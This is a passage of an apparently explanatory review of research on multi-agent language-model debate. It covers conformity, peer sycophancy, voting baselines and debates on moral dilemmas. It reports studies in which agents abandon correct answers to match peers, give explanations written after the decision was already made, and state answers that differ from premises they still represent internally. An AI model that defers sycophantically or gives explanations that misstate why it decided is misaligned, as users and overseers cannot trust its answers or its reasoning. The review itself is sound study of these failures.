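| Answer only | 32.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Assertion | 34.6% | 73.2% | 59.8% |
| Generic text | 20.8% | 85.8% | 60.0% |
| Mistaken argument about the question | 10.8% | 59.6% | 40.8% |

All three models did worst when the peer gave an argument about the question, so the content of reasons probably matters. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 13.4 points more often after generic text than after an assertion, while DeepSeek adopted it 12.0 points less often. Since the messages also differed in length and format, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the argument's quality.

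GPT-4o's low scores exaggerate how easily it gives in to a peer. In 193 of the 500 cases, the peer's wrong answer was the one GPT-4o had originally given, before the researchers told it that it had answered correctly. When GPT-4o accepted the peer's answer in these cases, it was returning to its own mistake. The other two models received the same 500 questions and messages, which were based on GPT-4o's answers rather than their own.

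*Who Convinced Whom?* tested the effects of the answer and the reasoning in real peer messages separately. Each debate used three copies of the same small open model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B). The researchers showed an agent either a peer's final answer alone or the peer's reasoning with the final answer line removed, then measured the odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own. For Qwen, the bare answer multiplied those odds by about 1.8 and the reasoning by about 3.7. The reasoning also had more influence than the bare answer in the other two models, at least on questions about values. But reasoning usually makes its conclusion obvious, so an agent shown only the reasoning may still be conforming to the answer.

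The same experiments give reason to doubt that the agents judge arguments only on their merits. Labelling a peer's text as the agent's own earlier response, with the wording unchanged, multiplied the odds that the agent would give the answer in that text by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Describing the peer as having a strong record on similar questions also increased its influence, more than calling it a professor did.

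### When the decision comes before the explanation

An agent that changes its answer usually writes an explanation. *Who Convinced Whom?* tested whether these explanations record how agents came to change their minds. It interrupted agents after they had read the latest messages but before they had written any reasoning, and made them answer immediately. The table covers only agents that went on to change their answers, and shows how often the immediate answer already matched the one they would later write.

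| Model | After reading peers | After reflection without peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

About half or more of the changes in debate were thus settled before the agent had explained them, and in many cases the explanation seems to elaborate a decision already made. The agent may still have been persuaded, since it had just read its peers' reasoning. But "I was convinced by Agent 2's argument" is therefore weak evidence that the argument caused the change.

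Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for signs of disagreement inside the model. They used questions that take two steps to answer, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" To answer "Madrid", a model first has to work out that the church is in Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. After an agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome". Some agents then gave in and said "Rome" too.

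Ni and Zou checked whether an agent's internal state still represented Spain when the agent gave its second answer. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into the words the model is disposed to produce. Their score is how often the unspoken country or city ranks among the top 100 words, minus the same rate for an unrelated place. They repeated the test with the agent's own earlier answer hidden.

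| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score of those that gave in, visible | Score of those that gave in, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In all four models, agents that gave in still represented the original premise to some degree when the earlier answer was hidden. An agent can therefore work out a step towards the correct answer while stating a different answer. In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the original premise restored the original answer in up to 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8–9% when an unrelated place was strengthened instead. Strengthening the premise had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

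The evidence doesn't establish that these agents privately believe their first answer, since a model can represent Spain without holding that Madrid is the answer. A low score doesn't prove a sincere change of mind either. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed, the score dropped close to zero in three of the four models, although nobody had tried to persuade them. Categories such as strict conformity are therefore best read as descriptions of how agents respond in different conditions. Agents in the same category may have changed their answers for different internal reasons.

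The table also shows how much conformity depends on the setup. Hiding one line of its own history made Qwen3.5-4B go from almost never giving in to nearly always giving in, while Llama gave in less often. Laustsen and colleagues found a similar difference between larger Qwen and Llama models.

### Better individuals, the same vote

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, reading peers' reasoning made individual agents more accurate but did not improve the group's decision. A majority vote of the five agents was right on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions, both after self-reflection and after the agents had read each other's answers and reasoning. The version with peer reasoning used 57% more tokens. A single first answer was right 75.1% of the time on average.

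Debate can make individual agents more accurate without making their majority vote more accurate, because the size of the majority doesn't affect the result. If three of five agents are right before a debate and all five are right after it, individual accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the vote is correct both times. Across a set of questions, the vote becomes more accurate only if debate corrects more majorities than it makes wrong.

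*Who Convinced Whom?* found that majorities usually prevail. Among groups that began split 2–1 and became unanimous, 73–83% settled on the majority's initial answer. Three rounds of debate improved on the initial vote by about one percentage point in two of the models, but not clearly in the third. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1–7.4 points more common after debate than when agents only reflected. By round twelve, 94–99% of the debating groups that began divided had become unanimous, compared with 36% when agents only reflected.

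The researchers expressed the lost independence as an effective number of voters. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' correctness on a question, three agents are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0$, they count as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, $\rho = 1$ and they count as one. On questions where the agents had at first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left them worth 1.02–1.07 voters, compared with 1.70–2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. Their final agreement is therefore hardly better evidence than one agent's answer.

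All these figures come from identical agents answering questions with fixed options. Hao and colleagues also allowed only one exchange, so their results don't show whether later rounds would correct a mistaken change.

### Judging the process as well as the outcome

Many debates have no answer key, so nobody can sort changes into corrections and errors. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, proposed judging such debates partly by how the agents interact. In each round, every agent takes a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and another model rates from 0 to 1 how well the agent justifies it. Pitre and colleagues calculate four measures from these numbers:

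- **Engagement** is the average size of the agents' changes in position, with well-justified changes counting for more.
- **Responsiveness** measures how often agents move closer to the previous average position of the others, again weighted by justification.
- **Influence asymmetry** measures how far one agent dominates. An agent gets credit whenever another makes a justified move towards its previous position.
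- **Balance** is high when disagreement shrinks gradually and low when it collapses at once or keeps rising and falling.

If $p_a$ is agent $a$'s share of the total influence among $A$ agents, asymmetry is

$$1 + \frac{\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log A},$$

which is 0 when all agents are equally influential and 1 when one agent has all the influence. If two of three agents share the influence equally and the third has none, it is about 0.37.

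For balance, let $C_{\max}$ be the largest fall in disagreement in one round, $C_{\text{total}}$ the fall over the whole debate, and $V$ the number of times disagreement switches between rising and falling. Over $T$ rounds, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\text{Balance} = \left(1 - \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{V}{T-2}\right).$$

Suppose disagreement falls from 2 to 0 in equal steps over five rounds. Each step is 0.5, so balance is 0.75. If it falls from 2 to 0 in a single step and stays there, balance is 0. A group that gives in immediately would get this low score, but so would one that notices an obvious mistake and corrects it at once.

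The measures respond to the failures they are meant to detect. When Pitre and colleagues told agents never to change their positions, engagement fell by 81% and balance by only 22%. When they made one agent dominate, the score for evenly shared influence fell the most.

They also compared the measures with human opinion, using simulated debates about city planning and politics. Annotators read two transcripts and chose the one with better deliberation. The four measures together matched their choice in 70–75% of comparisons, while choosing by whether the agents had reached consensus matched it in 51–57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that consensus is a poor measure of deliberation. It is weaker evidence for the new measures, because the annotators were told to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are close to what the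 measures capture.

Pitre and colleagues also checked whether debates reached the correct answer on 100 MMLU-Pro questions. When the first majority was wrong, debates with high process scores ended on the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. Some of this difference may come from the scoring itself, because changing answers raises the engagement score, and a group usually has to change answers to recover from a wrong majority. Accuracy levelled off or fell at the upper end of several measures.

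Responsiveness can also include changes that peers didn't cause, a weakness the self-reflection control could address. Suppose an agent at −2, whose peers average +1, ignores them and moves to 0 because of its own prior. It is now closer to the group, so it counts as responsive if it writes a good justification. On multiple-choice questions, any justified switch to an answer with more support among the other agents counts. GPT-4o was used both in this study and in Hao and colleagues' experiment on the same test. In their experiment, more than half of GPT-4o's moves to a peer's answer came from agents that also changed their answers when they saw no peers.

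## Sycophancy between debaters and its effect on accuracy

A debater with the right answer can help its group only if it keeps that answer long enough for the others to adopt it. Suppose two models disagree, and the one that is right always defers to its partner. They will agree on the wrong answer every time, whereas picking one of their first answers at random would be right half the time.

Yao and colleagues tried to measure how often debates go wrong in this way. Dropping a wrong answer for a good reason doesn't count as sycophancy, because it serves the task when the debate is meant to find the right answer.

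### Four group states and three measures

After each round, the group is in one of four states:

| | At least one debater is right | No debater is right |
|---|---|---|
| All give the same answer | Positive agreement (PA) | Negative agreement (NA) |
| Answers differ | Positive disagreement (PD) | Negative disagreement (ND) |

The **disagreement collapse rate** covers only the debates that begin in positive disagreement. It is the share of these that don't end in positive agreement:

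$$\text{DCR} = 1 - \frac{|\text{PD at the start and PA at the end}|}{|\text{PD at the start}|}.$$

The **negative agreement rate** is meant to measure how often a debater abandons a correct answer during a disagreement, but the published formula is calculated over whole groups. It gives the share of positive disagreements where no debater is correct one round later.

Yao and colleagues compute the **sycophancy score** by having another model, GPT-5-mini, rate the dialogue from 0 to 100 on how much a debater echoes the others instead of reasoning independently. They average these ratings over rounds and partners.

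Suppose two debaters begin in positive disagreement on ten questions. After one round, both are right on four, both are wrong on three, and they are still split on the other three, with one of them right. The collapse rate is 60% and the negative agreement rate is 30%. Yet the debaters have become slightly more accurate, going from 10 right answers out of 20 before the round to 11 after it.

### Collapse rates for Qwen and Llama

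Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B debated in groups of two or three for five rounds, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The debaters were told to give the most accurate answer possible and were given each other's solutions "as additional advice". In some runs, Qwen also judged the debate and had to choose one debater's answer.

The table shows results on CommonsenseQA. The single-model column gives the accuracy of the better model in the group.

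| Debaters | Single model | Accuracy, no judge | Collapse rate, no judge | Accuracy, judge | Collapse rate, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 85.50% | 83.62% | 81.71% | 86.65% | 41.27% |
| Two Llama | 85.01% | 83.70% | 86.36% | 85.25% | 41.18% |
| One of each | 85.50% | 81.00% | 80.41% | 86.49% | 35.51% |
| Three Qwen | 85.50% | 85.59% | 43.36% | 86.08% | 50.00% |
| Three Llama | 85.01% | 84.52% | 49.35% | 85.42% | 38.89% |

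Collapse was common among positive disagreements but affected few questions overall. Two Llamas failed to turn 86.36% of their positive disagreements into correct agreement, yet scored only 1.3 points below one Llama alone. That loss implies positive disagreement on about 4% of questions, assuming each Llama was right in half of these disagreements and unresolved ones counted as wrong. On MMLU-Pro, where the models made more mistakes, about 10% of all two-debater debates began in positive disagreement and did not end in correct agreement.

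Three Qwen debaters reached 72.10% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, compared with 66.46% for a single Qwen. But a vote on the three models' first answers could also beat a single model, so this comparison can't show that the discussion helped.

The judge's collapse rates are lower partly by definition, because a judge has to choose an answer and so the debate can't end in a stand-off. When two debaters disagree and one is right, choosing between them at random would give a collapse rate of 50%. The judge's rate for two Llamas is 41.18%, which is only a little better.

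### Problems with the measures

The collapse rate counts stubbornness as well as giving in. If both debaters keep their first answers for five rounds, the debate counts as a collapse even though neither gave in. In a group of three, one stubborn dissenter is enough for a collapse, even if the other two are right and win the vote.

Extreme agreeableness can also produce lasting disagreement. Debaters in this format revise at the same time, so if both always adopt the other's answer, they swap answers every round and never agree. The high rates for pairs could come from either habit. It would help to report separately how many debates ended in agreement on a wrong answer.

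Yao and colleagues conclude that debaters usually lose correct answers through superficial agreement. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.902 on CommonsenseQA between the negative agreement rate and the sycophancy score. However, the grader that assigns the sycophancy score sees the changes of answer that the score is supposed to explain. Its instructions include looking for signs that a debater "changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning". Dropping a correct answer to match a partner therefore tends to raise both numbers, even if the debater reasoned well.

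A fairer test would hide the answers from the grader or check how it scores debaters that switch to a correct answer. If those debaters score equally high, the score measures willingness to change answers more than sycophancy. The experiment also had no self-reflection control, so debaters might have abandoned some of their answers even without a debate.

If models give up correct answers to please each other, rewarding accuracy should make them do so less often. Wynn and Satija tested this more directly by telling debaters that each correct answer earned a payoff of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and that their goal was to maximise the total. The debaters abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Wynn and Satija concluded that sycophancy alone can't explain why debates fail.

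The result is evidence, though not strong evidence, against a simple tendency to please. The ordinary prompt already included an instruction to be accurate, and the payoff existed only as a sentence in the prompt. A debater that treats its peers' answers as good evidence would also be expected to behave the same way under the new incentive.

### Mixing agreeable and stubborn debaters

Yao and colleagues also varied how agreeable the debaters were, using eight system prompts. At one extreme, a "troublemaker" was told to put accuracy first even if it meant disagreeing. At the other, a "peacemaker" was told to try to please the other agents even if accuracy suffered. They tested every combination, including debaters with no such instruction.

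The least accurate groups were usually made up of peacemakers. The most accurate often combined a peacemaker with troublemakers, as with one Llama and two Qwens on CommonsenseQA. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend a mix, arguing that one debater has to challenge the others and another has to be willing to change its answer. But on the same test, the most accurate pair of one Qwen and one Llama consisted of two troublemakers.

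The best combinations of personas raised accuracy only slightly. Two Qwens scored between 81.98% and 83.87% on CommonsenseQA, depending on their personas, compared with 83.62% without personas. One Qwen and one Llama scored between 78.95% and 82.06%, compared with 81.00% without personas. For both pairs, the worst combination lowered accuracy by more than the best one raised it. The largest difference between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, for a Llama and a Qwen on MMLU-Pro.

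Even these gains may be overstated, because the researchers picked the best of up to 81 combinations on the same questions they used to score it. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 70%, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so some combination will look good by luck.

Personas can also lower accuracy by themselves. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) gave debaters unusual reasoning styles, such as that of a Zen master who speaks in koans. They tested 23 open models on questions that included a CommonsenseQA sample. On that sample, compared with three debaters without personas, three with nearly identical personas scored 7.3 points lower and three with very different personas scored 4.4 points lower. These personas were unrelated to agreeableness, but the result is a reason to compare any mix of personas with debaters that have none.

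Researchers were already asking in 2023 how much disagreement to request from debaters, but their concern then was the opposite of sycophancy. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues found that a model reflecting alone tended to repeat its first answer, even when it was wrong, so they added an opponent to challenge it. They tested instructions ranging from full consensus to disagreement on every point. A moderate instruction worked best on translations of ambiguous Chinese sentences. It did not require a set amount of disagreement, so a debater could concede when its opponent was right.

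### Revision with and without peers

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) includes the control that Yao and colleagues lacked. Ten copies of a small model answered a question, revised their answers twice, and voted. In the debate condition, each copy saw the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. One control used self-reflection, and another gave each copy reasoning about unrelated problems to read, to test whether extra text in the prompt has an effect by itself.

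The tests were GSM-Hard (school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers) and MMLU-Hard (difficult university-level and professional questions). The table gives the accuracy of the final vote.

| Model | Test | Debate | Self-reflection | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
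| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

Debate scored below self-reflection every time and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. It was significantly worse than the better of the two controls for Qwen and Ministral, but not for Llama. For these small models, reading relevant arguments from copies of themselves seems to have been no better than reading irrelevant ones, and sometimes worse.

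In the worst result, Ministral agents that had a correct answer on GSM-Hard lost it 70.0% of the time after reading their peers' text. But the agents agreed with each other less than in the self-reflection control, with 42.3% giving the most common answer, compared with 55.2% in the control. The peers' text apparently disrupted the model's reasoning without pulling it towards a shared answer.

Ministral did poorly in debate on MMLU-Hard partly because its replies were cut off. With a limit of 350 tokens, 82.2% of its replies in the last round ended before giving an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, debate trailed self-reflection by 3.3 points instead of 26.3.

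The paper reports "modal sycophancy" rates of up to 85.5% in its main experiments and describes them as the rate at which agents abandon their own reasoning for the most common peer answer. But in at least some of its appendix tables, the measure includes every agent whose answer matches the most common one, even if the agent never changed its answer. By that measure, ten copies of a model that independently got an easy question right would score 100%. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, had sycophancy rates of 93.8–97.4%, although only 2.2–6.1% of its agents changed their answers in a given round.

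Another of the paper's measures has a similar weakness. The "oracle gap" is the difference between how often at least one agent has the correct answer and how often the vote is correct. The researchers attribute this gap largely to sycophancy. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, however, it was 13.7 points after debate and 21.0 points in the self-reflection control, where agents had no other agents to defer to.

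Accuracy can stagnate even when debaters correct errors at a higher rate than they make new ones. Qwen agents on MMLU-Hard lost 12.9% of their correct answers after reading their peers' responses and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. At these rates, if 60 of 100 agents are right at the start, the group loses about 7.7 correct answers and gains about 7.6. The more accurate a group is at the start, the better its debaters must be at telling right answers from wrong ones to keep accuracy from falling.

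### How much the first vote achieves

Much of the improvement credited to debate can be obtained by voting on the debaters' first answers, before they read each other's. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks and compared a vote on the first answers with several debate formats.

| Model | Single model | Vote on first answers | Best debate format |
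|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Voting beat the best debate format for both models. For Qwen, the whole difference came from the simple arithmetic benchmark, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. The two methods were about equal on the other six benchmarks. Debate also gave Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents no gain over a matched vote.

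Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each debater holds a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer in proportion to the weights. After reading the latest answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If the correct answer has weight $a$ out of a total of $A$, and $c$ of the $n$ answers it reads are correct, its new probability of answering correctly is

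$$p' = \frac{a+c}{A+n}.$$

Suppose the weights are 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so $p = 0.6$. The debater reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being correct. On average three are correct, and adding the counts to the weights gives $p' = (3+3)/(5+5) = 0.6$. A particular debate may raise or lower the probability, but its expected value stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

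The proof requires that the agents a debater reads are, on average, as likely to be right as the debater itself, which is true of identical copies at the start. More importantly, the debaters in the model only count answers and can't tell whether one argument is better than another. The theorem therefore describes a debate in which conformity is the only influence, and it can't show that real debaters ignore reasons. Hao and colleagues' agents violated its assumptions, since they followed a lone dissenter more often when the dissenter was right. Still, in Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of individual debaters stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

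If this account is right, debate needs something that favours correct answers. When Choi and colleagues froze every correct answer as soon as it appeared, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. Because this method requires an answer key, they also tried two rules that don't. Under one, a debater keeps its answer if it matches the previous majority. Under the other, it adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. These rules raised the average to 75.2% and 75.8%, slightly below the first vote. Both make debaters conform more, so the original debates probably lost more accuracy from agents abandoning a correct majority than from agents deferring to the majority too much.

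Wynn and Satija made the same before-and-after comparison on three tasks, using ten groups of three drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Two rounds of debate lowered the accuracy of the vote in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. The largest loss (12.0 points, for one Llama and two Mistrals) and the largest gain (5.6 points, for one of each model) were both on general knowledge questions.

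Ferreira and colleagues' results are more favorable to debate. They compared three debaters over three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers, so both methods produced nine answers. Averaged over 23 models, debate matched voting on arithmetic, word problems and general knowledge, but scored 2.3 points lower on commonsense questions. They also found that long debate transcripts had been overflowing the models' context windows, the amount of text a model can process at once. Before they fixed this, debate scored 1.8 points below voting; afterward, the two were level. Earlier studies with the same undetected problem may have underestimated debate.

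In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, the debaters corrected more errors than they introduced, and nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat through the fifth round. The plateau fits Yao and colleagues' finding that sycophancy scores rise in later rounds, but it could also mean that the debaters had run out of new arguments.

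### When exchange helps

The best evidence that discussion can beat voting comes from a task in which two models look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, used the same models in competitive, consensus-seeking and collaborative debates. Competitive debaters tried to win over a judge, while consensus-seeking debaters revised their answers towards agreement. Collaborative debaters supplied evidence the other had missed, accepted its correct points and looked for weaknesses in their own claims, and the judge then decided.

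The table shows averages over ten runs. The F2 score combines the share of flagged answers that contain an error with the share of errors found, and gives more weight to the second.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
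| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Every pair did best with collaboration, in which the models were asked to help each other find the answer, though GPT-4o mini still did worse with Mistral as a partner than alone. Consensus-seeking, in which they were asked to agree, helped only the first pair, whose members had similar scores. Models seeking consensus settled their disagreements largely without regard to who was right.

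The collaborative pairs also beat voting that used the same number of tokens. Voting over repeated samples from both models levelled off at a score of about 82, even with 28 model calls. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to the models making different errors. In the pairs they examined, a judge that always sided with the correct model would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's errors.

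These results call for caution because F2 can give a high score to a judge that flags too much. If 60% of the answers contained errors, a judge that flagged every answer would score 88. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, the first pair beat the better model by only 1.4 points, and that was in a single run. The collaborative version also made several changes at once, including adding a program that checked quotations, so the shared goal may not explain all of the improvement.

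Debate between different models doesn't always improve accuracy. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for single-model teams, but scored 1.04 points below a vote among the same models. *The Cost of Consensus* found that a team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard with debate and 50.0% with self-reflection, but on MMLU-Hard it did worse with debate (48.0% against 54.5%). A team of Qwen3-8B copies improved on MMLU-Hard from 86% in the first vote to 90% after debate, but the test had only 100 questions. FORD's gains came from pairs of models with similar scores, which fits Chen and colleagues' results better than it fits a general rule that mixing models helps.

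Debate may help most when the most common answer is wrong, because voting can't correct that. Liang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 200 problems with tempting wrong answers. One asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The intuitive answer is three, but the correct one is four. The model scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with a vote over several attempts and 37.0% with debate. One debater had to disagree with the other, which gave the group a reason to consider answers other than the obvious one.

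Better information about confidence might help debaters decide when to give way. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) tested a method that started from more varied answers and had agents state calibrated confidence. It beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. Calibration matters because a model's stated confidence can be almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen2.5-7B's average stated confidence on GSM-Hard problems was 99.1 out of 100 when its first answer was right and 97.6 when it was wrong.

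## Agreement on questions that have no correct answer

Some questions have no answer key, such as whether a guest was rude to leave a wedding early or whether euthanasia can be justified. When models converge on an answer to such a question, researchers can't use accuracy to judge whether the models were right to agree.

Researchers can also test the agreement by changing who speaks first and seeing whether the verdict changes. They can compare the models with groups of people, or check which facts remain at the end of the discussion. They can also make the options meaningless, so that an agent can base its choice only on what the others chose. These tests give some idea of what a verdict depended on, but they don't show that it is right.

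### Moral dilemmas and the order of speaking

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. The researchers chose the posts from early 2025 that had divided readers most. The models could blame the poster, clear the poster, blame everyone, blame no one or ask for more information. The researchers told them to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and to change their minds if necessary, but not just to reach a consensus.

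In the simultaneous format, two models each gave a verdict and an explanation without seeing the other's. If the verdicts differed, each model read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. The percentages below are shares of all 1,000 dilemmas.

| Pair (first and second model) | Never agreed | First model revised | Second model revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 9.4% | 28.2% | 3.1% |
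| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 17.4% | 0.6% | 41.2% |

These figures understate how often some models revised their verdicts after disagreeing, because they also count debates in which the first verdicts matched. Claude and GPT agreed immediately on 66.1% of dilemmas. In the remaining debates, Claude revised its verdict about 83% of the time and GPT about 9%.

The models began with different leanings. GPT cleared the author in 78.8% of dilemmas when paired with Claude and 84.9% when paired with Gemini, while Claude did so in about 55% and Gemini in about 51%. Gemini blamed the author alone in about a third. Because GPT rarely changed its verdict, the joint verdicts moved towards its view. The published rates imply that GPT and Gemini jointly cleared the author in at least 67% of all dilemmas, and GPT and Claude in at least 66%.

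This doesn't establish that GPT's arguments were better or more persuasive. When the researchers asked each model for verdicts outside any debate, Gemini cleared the author in only about 27% of dilemmas, roughly half its rate in the first round of a debate, before it had read anything from its partner. The debate instructions alone seem to have changed many of its verdicts, so some of its later revisions may also have had little to do with GPT's reasons. Gemini gave only one verdict in each solo run, so these runs can't show how often it would have revised on a second look.

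In the turn-taking format, the second model sees the first one's verdict before giving its own. In the opening round, GPT agreed with Claude nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but Claude agreed with GPT only about 40% of the time when GPT went first. The two agreed 66.1% of the time when neither could see the other's verdict, so seeing GPT's verdict may have made Claude less likely to agree with it.

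The researchers separated two tendencies with a statistical model. Leaving out its terms for the dilemma, the model's general leaning and the verdicts of earlier rounds, the score for verdict $v$ is

$$\alpha\,[\text{own last verdict was } v] + \gamma\,n_v,$$

where $n_v$ is the number of models that have already given $v$ in the current round. Inertia, $\alpha$, makes a model repeat itself, and $\gamma$ makes it follow the models that spoke just before it. The table converts both into multipliers of the odds.

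| Model | Repeating its own last verdict | Each earlier speaker in the round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 |

If GPT has a 20% chance of blaming everyone, one earlier speaker with that verdict would raise the chance to about 70% (from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 2.3 to 1). Claude's chance would stay at about 20%. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers tested separately, became less likely to give a verdict that another model had just given, and its odds of doing so fell by about half.

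Depending on the format, GPT was therefore either the model least likely to change its verdict or the one most likely to adopt another model's. Perhaps it tends to keep a verdict it has already written, and when it answers second it has not yet written one.

Instructions also affected whether the models agreed. In the simultaneous format, the researchers tried a "balanced" prompt, which gave consensus the same weight as correctness, and an "adversarial" one, which prioritized convincing the opponent. The table shows how often the models failed to agree.

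| Pair | Original prompt | Balanced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

The researchers concluded that the balanced prompt did not raise consensus, but in their figures consensus rose clearly for GPT and Gemini. Even under the adversarial prompt, every pair agreed on at least 76% of dilemmas. Under the balanced prompt, GPT revised its answers more often than before but was still the least flexible of the three models.

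The models' explanations also grew more alike. Another model labelled the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. When a debate went from disagreement to consensus, the overlap in values rose by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% when the disagreement lasted. The researchers see a strong link between shared values and consensus, but it is unclear which leads to the other. A model that changes its verdict to clear the author has to justify the new verdict, and the obvious justification is often the one its partner has just given.

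### Role-played groups and human groups

People also influence one another in discussion, so some convergence between models would be unsurprising. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human groups converge. They assigned 2,832 people in the United States to 708 groups of four and gave each group one of 107 topics. Participants privately recorded their opinions on a six-point scale from −2.5 to 2.5 before and after three rounds of discussion. In each round, they wrote a short post and then chatted for four minutes with a different member of the group.

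The researchers then built a "digital twin" of each participant, a language model given the person's demographic details, initial opinion, reasons and first post. In one test, the twin wrote the person's next message in the real human conversation. In the other, the four twins held the whole conversation themselves.

To measure convergence, Chuang and colleagues compared the spread of opinions within a group (the standard deviation) before and after discussion. If four members start at −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 and finish at −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the spread falls from about 1.8 to 0.5. Among people, the average change in spread was close to zero for both public posts and private opinions. The twins converged substantially more on both measures, although they started from the same opinions.

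The comparison used seven topics on which there is a scientific consensus, such as whether the position of the planets at a person's birth can influence personality. Some of the twins' convergence may therefore have been movement towards the accepted answer rather than towards one another. The other 100 topics, including euthanasia, had no such answer, but the published comparison of group spread doesn't cover them. Comparing the twins with human groups also measures how realistic their discussions are rather than how good they are, since four people who remain divided over astrology haven't necessarily reasoned better than four models that agree about it.

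Chuang and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 8B on messages that participants had written. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to produce the person's next message, and direct preference optimisation raised the probability of that message relative to the model's own. Both methods brought the convergence of the model's groups much closer to that of people, including on topics left out of the training. In full conversations on those topics, the average distance between the twins' stances and the participants' fell from 1.68 points to 1.47 with supervised fine-tuning and 1.36 with direct preference optimisation.

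Neither method rewarded a group for staying divided, since the model only learned from one message at a time. The result suggests that strong convergence comes partly from how developers train chat models and isn't inevitable when several of them talk. But for every model tested, the twins were further from the human stances when they talked to each other than when they answered real human messages, probably because small departures accumulated.

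### The Change-My-View debates

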